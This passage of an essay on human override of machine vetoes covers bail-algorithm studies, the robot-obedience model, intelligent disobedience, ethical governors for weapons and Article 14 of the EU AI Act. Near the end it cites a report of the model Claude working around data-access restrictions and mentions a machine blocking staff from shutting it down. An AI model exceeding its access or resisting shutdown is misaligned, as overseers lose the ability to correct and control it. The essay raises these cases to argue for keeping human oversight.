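The call workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves, so they had some information that the fault in the score had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, though their study could not test either. Workers who start after such a model is in place may need deliberate practice at deciding without it.

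Extra information did not help most of the judges. Those who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse, and for defendants who were similar on the recorded facts. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The less successful judges gave too much weight to weak signs, such as an address in another state, and too little to stronger ones, such as a warning from the officer who had interviewed the defendant. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

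In a survey, these judges rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the successful judges did, while the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money. The groups did not differ in years of experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Overrides can also shift harm from one group to another. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that judges in Kentucky rejected recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black, which widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often departed from its advice, which prevented some of this harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant effect on racial gaps in Allegheny County. A designer who adds an override has to check who benefits, as well as whether decisions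 improve on average.

Pressure on decision-makers does not reliably improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct barely changed. Requiring people to give reasons for overriding a veto could fail in the same way if they accept the veto only to avoid defending themselves.

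Recommendations can affect blame as well as beliefs. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, which Albright thinks was partly because it changed how much blame the judge could face for such a decision. A veto probably has a similar effect. An operator who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will be on record as having ignored the machine, so some operators will give way even when they are right. In the rule above, this lowers *b* and makes the override less useful.

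### From overriding advice to overriding a veto

Except where Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval, these people were rejecting advice. Overriding a veto takes more effort than rejecting advice, and people who make that effort may be more confident in their decision. If so, overrides of vetoes should be right more often than the bail results suggest. But a veto comes after the operator has decided, and people may defend a choice they have made more stubbornly than one they are still considering.

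The tasks also differ in how well people can check the answer. Bail judges predict what someone will do months later, which nobody can know for certain, whereas a pilot who thinks a terrain map is wrong may be able to look out of the window. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found people ignoring algorithms in prediction tasks and trusting machines too much in tasks that have a discoverable answer, such as reading cockpit instruments. Most vetoes in this subject are closer to the second group, where the typical failure is that operators accept a wrong veto, which an override cannot fix.

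The bail study supports keeping an override where the operator has relevant facts that the machine lacks, and watching closely how people use it. It shows that an override can make decisions worse even when trained professionals use it, so an employer should measure the results instead of assuming that a human check helps. The study does not justify removing overrides from cockpits or clinics.

### A robot that infers what its owner wants

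*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine should follow an order. In the paper's model, a human and a robot want the same outcome, but only the human knows exactly what it is. The human gives an order at each step. The robot treats the orders as evidence of what the human wants, then takes the action that is best according to its current estimate.

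The human sometimes makes mistakes. The chance that the human orders an action with value *Q* is proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), so a larger *β* means more random orders. If one of two actions is better by 2 points, the human orders it 88 percent of the time when *β* is 1 and 73 percent of the time when *β* is 2.

A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is the average extra value it achieves compared with a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of correct assumptions never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the human makes no mistakes. This is because each order reflects one noisy choice, while the robot estimates what the human wants from all the orders so far. Given enough orders, the robot obeys only when the order is the best one. When the human makes more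 mistakes, the robot has more chances to improve on the orders, but it also takes longer to learn what the human wants.

The result changes when the robot's assumptions are wrong. In the model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or cost. If the robot's list of features leaves out something the human cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the list includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more often than it would with the right list and still does better than one that always obeys.

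The Philadelphia drug alert had this gap because its rule did not consider whether the patient needed both drugs. Repeating the order may not help. In the model, the robot never carries out an order that would be wrong under every set of wishes it can represent, no matter how often the human repeats the order. In that case, the human needs an override that does not depend on changing the machine's estimate.

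Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its estimate would have agreed with each order taken alone. With one common method of estimation, a robot that has the right features should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should continue to obey. In the simulation, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. A hospital could similarly run a new veto silently and ask clinicians about the orders it would have blocked.

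The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their assumptions are reliable. The proof does not settle the case of an impaired operator. The simulated human errs at a constant rate, but a real driver who gives sensible orders in the afternoon may be drunk by midnight. The model also leaves out third parties, whom a drunk driver endangers even if the car correctly infers what the driver wants.

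### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs refuse some orders already. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward and a car is coming, the dog stays put. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines should have the same ability, and describes five steps that lead to a refusal:

1. The machine has a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, such as reaching a shop.
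3. It infers how the handler plans to get there.
4. It checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal.
5. If so, it proposes another plan, asks a question or refuses.

Inferring the plan lets the machine object early. A guide robot might predict that a route leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage, even though the next turn is safe. It can then suggest a different street before the turn instead of having to refuse at the kerb. Most of the vetoes described so far lack this advantage because they respond to one action at a time.

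A guide dog cannot explain in detail why it has stopped. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (2025) suggests adding a camera system that identifies the reason and announces it by voice. This should make overrides safer, because handlers would insist less often when the dog is right to refuse and more often when it is wrong. For example, a handler who hears "parked car" can decide to walk round it, while one who hears "moving car" has a reason to wait.

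Mirsky thinks refusal suits navigation better than surgery or teaching, because navigation has clear goals, definite rules and immediate feedback. Mirsky also warns that people could turn a machine against its own safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey, and recommends starting with tasks in which human and machine fully share a goal, setting clear limits on what the machine may do alone, and leaving ultimate control with its human designers.

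Designers' control over the system leaves open what the operator may do on the spot. One of Mirsky's examples is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. A lawyer may have chosen odd wording deliberately, and the software's designer is not there to ask. The example also conflicts with Mirsky's description of such tools, which leaves the decision to the user. A warning that stayed visible until someone had reviewed the document would protect it without changing the lawyer's words.

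### Weapons that refuse unlawful orders

In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a design for military robots that would not fire when an attack broke the laws of war. He argued that soldiers sometimes commit crimes out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and that a robot would not. A component called the ethical governor would check each proposed attack against written constraints and block any that violated them. This veto is rule-based, although the robot would also need to identify what was in front of it.

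A human could override the robot's refusal, but would have to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. The robot would keep a record, so investigators could see who overrode it and why.

Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey object that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, or judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Such errors could make a robot refuse a lawful order, or let an unlawful attack pass without objection, and soldiers might take its silence as approval. Allowing an override creates a separate problem, because the officer who gave an unlawful order may be the person entitled to insist on it. A record of the override deters that officer only if someone outside the chain of command reads it and can act on it.

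Removing the override would create the opposite danger, since a robot that mistook attackers for civilians could leave soldiers undefended. Even if both errors did equal harm, whether to allow an override would depend on how often the refusals were right. With the insistence rates from the first example, 20 and 90 percent, an override would do more harm than good if 90 percent of refusals were right. If only half were right, the required ratio would drop to 0.22 and the override would be worthwhile. Giving the override to a military lawyer or a separate command would reduce the conflict of interest, if there were time to ask.

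### The EU's requirement for human oversight

Once the EU AI Act's rules for the systems it classes as high-risk apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems for human oversight. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, disregard, override or reverse its outputs, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks and the context. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

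Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not directly cover cars and civil aircraft, which have their own safety laws. It gives the power of override to the people assigned to oversight, who need not be the people operating the machine, so a hospital could presumably assign a pharmacist to lift a veto on a doctor's order. A veto that the operator cannot override may therefore comply with Article 14 if someone else can reverse it.

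Article 14 does not specify how long an override should last. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that human interventions should be temporary and that the machine should resume by itself, so that nobody can forget to switch it back on. This suits a parking system that a driver pauses while children walk past. Automatic resumption would be dangerous if the machine were faulty, as it was on the 737 MAX, whose software resumed after five seconds. An override made for an unusual case should end when the case does, but an override of a failed machine should last until the machine is repaired. Herrmann adds that if people have to intervene routinely, their organisation should reconfigure or replace the system.

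### Who should have the last word

Herrmann argues that humans must be able to veto AI decisions, partly because people decide better when a case is ambiguous or information is missing. The bail results suggest that people don't always decide better in such cases, since predicting misconduct is a task of this kind and most judges did it worse than a simple points system.

A better argument for allowing overrides is that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour, and cannot yet verify what goals the training has produced. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took actions it should not have, such as working around restrictions on data access. If a system with unverified goals could block people and nobody could override it, an error in those goals would be hard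 to correct. A good record in ordinary cases would be limited reassurance, because the system might behave differently in situations its developers had not tested.

This argument applies only weakly to a breath-test interlock, whose single rule an engineer can read. It applies much more strongly to a learned system that takes over and acts for a long time than to one that can only block an action. But blocking an action can be dangerous too, for example if a machine prevents staff from shutting it down.

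Even at its strongest, the argument shows only that some human must be able to overrule the machine, not that this should be the person whose fitness is in doubt. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and others proposed: overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, the right intentions and control over their own behaviour. It gives fatigue and drunkenness as examples of how the last condition can fail.

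Drunk drivers may insist just as firmly when the car is right as when it is wrong, so their insistence is weak evidence that the car is wrong. Giving the override to another person can provide better evidence. A passenger could take a breath test and drive, a control-room supervisor could review an operator's order, or a remote assistant could look at the road through the car's cameras and speak to the driver. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends spreading oversight over several people, with some handling individual cases and others looking for patterns over weeks. It also warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

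The substitute has to meet the same four conditions. A remote assistant is probably sober but cannot smell the smoke that the driver is fleeing. A passenger can smell it, but may be drunk too, or afraid of the driver. A supervisor may be under pressure to keep production going. The designer has to compare these people's judgment with the operator's and account for the harm caused by waiting for their decision.

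A pilot in a diving fighter has no time to ask anyone, so the pilot must be able to override the system. A driver in a parked car usually has a few minutes to call someone, so the car needs to allow a short emergency trip after a failed test only if nobody answers.
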